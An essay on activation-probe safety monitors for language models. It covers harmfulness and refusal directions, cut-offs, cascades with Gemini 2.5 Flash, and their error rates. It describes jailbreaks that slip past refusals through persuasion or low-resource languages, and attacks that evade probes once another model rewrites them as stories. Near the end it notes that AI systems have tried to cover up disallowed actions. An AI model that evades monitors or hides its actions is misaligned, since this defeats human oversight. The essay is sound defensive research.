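In 2025, Zhao, Huang and colleagues reported in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different places in a prompt. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the request. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were similar to those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model answered.

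The model might have misjudged those requests by the end of the prompt. To test this, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer for harmless requests from no to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction usually didn't, although either push could make the model refuse.

A model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it, and a monitor can make use of this disagreement. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor from the harmfulness representation and tested it on Qwen2, using harmful requests that had got past the model's refusal through persuasion. The monitor classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. However, according to a summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, harmfulness directions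 can vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A monitor that uses a single harmfulness direction might therefore underestimate some kinds of harm.

How much information a model's refusals share with a monitor of moral content seems to depend on the model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, took 42 pairs of matched requests and copied parts of OLMo-3-7B's activations from one request to the other. Copying only the part along 16 directions for moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgment, but only 24% of the effect on refusal. The sample is small, and a confidence interval for the difference includes zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar test gave 79% for judgment and 85% for refusal, so a monitor of moral content would read much the same information as that model's refusals use.

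A model can also represent a request as harmful but fail to refuse it because of the language it is written in. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 88% of harmful requests in ten languages that are common on the web, such as English and French, but only 44% in six less common ones, such as Swahili and Yoruba. A harmfulness direction learned from the common languages still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time.

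### Errors near the cut-off and on unfamiliar data

In the less common languages, harmful requests scored lower, so fewer of them reached the range where the models refuse. Such a shift can make a monitor fail even if it still ranks cases correctly. If every strength in the invented example fell by 0.2, dishonest tasks would still score well above honest ones. But with its cut-off still at 0.6, the monitor would miss 16% of the clearly dishonest tasks instead of about 0.1%.

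Moving the cut-off can correct such a shift. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful examples and the same number of harmless ones from the new language were often enough to improve the classification. Someone still has to notice the shift and label those examples.

Kramár and colleagues measured errors on several kinds of data. The table compares a simple probe that averages its score over all tokens, the improved probe they selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to classify the same requests.

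| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that developed over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
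| Missed attacks after another model rewrote them | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Legitimate security questions resemble attacks, and the selected probe raised about ten times as many false alarms on them as on ordinary requests. The people who ask these questions are among those who most need the help a false alarm might block.

The averaging probe failed on long prompts because it diluted the signal. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up one part in 9,000 of the average. The selected probe instead calculates a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so a longer prompt has more windows that could trigger a false alarm. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a prompt with 900,000 windows would trigger at least one 59% of the time. The selected probe raised false alarms on only 1.2% of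 long harmless prompts, but a related design did so on 82%.

### An "unsure" outcome and a second cut-off

A monitor could report "absent" below 0.4, "present" above 0.6 and "unsure" in between. A small disturbance could then not turn "absent" directly into "present". But it could still turn "absent" into "unsure", and Lamport's continuity argument about the driver at the railway crossing applies to both new boundaries. The extra outcome helps only if the system handles unsure cases differently from the other two. If it treats them as absent, the result is the same as a single cut-off at 0.6.

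The system also has to recognise which cases are uncertain. Gondil asked each model to predict whether it would refuse a request and to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, then gave it the request in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the highest confidence for 85% of requests, and 98.3% of those predictions were correct. The remaining 15% of requests contained about two-thirds of its errors, so sending them to a person would be worthwhile. GPT-5.2 chose the highest confidence about as often, but those predictions contained 80% of its errors. Human review of its less confident predictions would catch only a fifth of its errors.

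A monitor can also use two cut-offs to raise an alarm at one level and clear it at a lower one. If a feature's strength over successive tokens is 0.58, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.62, a monitor with a single cut-off at 0.6 switches on, off and on again. If it clears the alarm only below 0.4, the alarm stays on. In electronics, a circuit called a Schmitt trigger does the same for noisy signals.

This prevents flickering but not misses, since a strength that peaks at 0.59 never raises the alarm. It also makes the monitor's output depend on history. Two monitors that start at different points in the same conversation can give different outputs at a strength of 0.5, because only one of them processed the earlier peak. Kramár and colleagues' probe takes this to the extreme by keeping the highest window, so an alarm never clears. This catches an attack that occupies a few words of a long prompt, but a single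 false reading also flags the whole prompt.

### Passing doubtful cases to a slower classifier

A cascade uses a cheap classifier for clear cases and sends doubtful ones to a slower, more expensive one. In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, a probe decides the cases where its score is very low or very high, and the rest go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the cascade sent 8% of requests to Flash, it had a lower error rate than either classifier alone. At another setting, it still had a lower error rate than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, but *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found, on a different task, that a cascade can outperform both of its parts, even when the second classifier was worse than the probe.

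A second check is especially valuable because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. With the error rates in the table for ordinary requests and short attacks, the selected probe would catch 91 of the 100 attacks in a million requests but also raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about 1.3% of its alarms would be real.

A cascade can't correct a confident mistake by the probe, because the slower second classifier never sees that request. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* sometimes gave serious requests low scores because the requests contained humour. Such a score can fall below the doubtful range, and the cascade then treats the request as harmless. The second classifier also makes mistakes. Flash raised false alarms on legitimate security questions twice as often as the selected probe did. Past a certain point, sending Flash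 more requests increased the cascade's overall error.

The edges of the doubtful range are also cut-offs. When a server rechecks near-tied tokens, the edge does no harm if the fast and slow calculations agree there. In a cascade, a request just below the lower edge counts as harmless, while an almost identical one just above it goes to a classifier that may flag it as an attack. A wider range makes such disagreements rarer but requires more computation.

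### One decision for every reader

Circuit designers avoid conflicting readings by synchronizing a signal once and copying the settled result. A server could similarly record one decision about each request and use it in every later step, including the filter that blocks answers and the log that people review.

Aziz and colleagues apply this idea inside the model. Their classifier scores an activation and compares the score with a cut-off. If it labels the request harmful, the method adds a fixed amount of the harmfulness direction to the activation before passing it to later layers. Otherwise, the method removes that direction. Like a restoring gate, this moves intermediate values towards one side or the other.

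With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each of the six less common languages, the method raised refusals of harmful requests from 44% to 67% and of harmless requests from 10% to 13%. It strengthens the classifier's wrong decisions as well as its right ones, and the newly refused harmless requests tended to lie near the cut-off.

The later layers didn't always act on the decision. In Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of the harmful requests that still got through as harmful, but the model answered them even though the method had added the direction. In Gemma-2-9B, 94% of the remaining failures were the classifier's errors. A recorded decision guarantees agreement only among the components that have to follow it, so a filter outside the model would be more dependable here than adding a direction to its activations.

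Another approach is to train the model so that its harmfulness and refusal directions agree. *HARC* (2026) reports that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and proposes a fine-tuning method that couples them.

If the model's refusal and the monitor relied on one decision, they would agree, but a request that got past one would also get past the other. The monitor that Zhao and colleagues built was useful because it could detect harm when the refusal had failed. For the spacecraft whose parallel synchronizers disagreed, any single decision would have been better than two conflicting ones. But a safety monitor has to be right as well as consistent, and a second, independent reading can help it be right.

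### Actions that are safe either way

Some doubtful cases don't need a decision, because one action is acceptable either way. If a request might be a student's question or preparation for an attack, the model can explain the general principle and leave out operational detail. An agent that might be about to delete the wrong files can move them to a recoverable folder instead. Metastability-containing circuits rely on the same idea.

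Models already give intermediate responses. Gondil found that Claude and GPT models often decline one part of a request and offer help with another, whereas Llama 3.1 405B usually either refuses or complies in full. Some of the instability in Larsen's data is switching between refusal and a partial answer, which may do little harm if the partial answer is safe.

Taking a cautious action in doubtful cases fails when no action suits both possibilities. A security engineer may need the same detail that would help an attacker, so a general answer doesn't meet the engineer's need, and a full answer is dangerous if the person asking is an attacker. Waiting for more information can help, but an intrusion in progress may not allow it. The system also still needs a boundary for which cases are doubtful enough for the cautious action. That boundary matters less if the cautious action has few drawbacks,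 since the system can then use it widely.

### Why a monitor's failure rate is hard to calculate

The number of cases that fall between the model's cut-off and a higher one in the monitor is

missed cases = ∫ n(s) ds, from the model's cut-off to the monitor's

where n(s) is the number of cases per unit of feature strength s. In the invented example, n(s) is 15,000 for borderline tasks and the gap is 0.1 wide, which gives the 1,500 misses in the table. If borderline tasks became ten times as common, the same monitor would miss 15,000.

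A synchronizer's failure rate also depends on its input, but engineers can measure or estimate every quantity in the formula, and the input's changes are spread evenly over the clock cycle. No comparable measurement or regularity determines n(s) for a monitor, because n(s) changes with the users, their languages and their tasks. A new version of the model can also change both the scores and the model's own cut-off.

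Extra settling time makes a synchronizer's failures exponentially rarer, but extra checks don't reliably do this for a monitor. The selected probe and Flash each missed 8.6% of short attacks. Together they would miss 0.7% if their misses were independent and 8.6% if they missed the same attacks. The true figure lies between these and depends on how similar the two classifiers' weaknesses are.

People may also look for the gap on purpose. The selected probe's miss rate rose from 8.6% to 42.5% when another model rewrote each attack as part of a story. Anyone can reword a prompt, whereas few attackers can control the timing of a chip's inputs. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their improvements don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and suggest combining probes with measures aimed at users' accounts.

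Anthropic is similarly cautious about monitors that read a model's internal activity. It already uses them in production, some based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Lindsey mentions attempts by Claude and other AI systems to cover up disallowed actions as one reason to develop such monitors.
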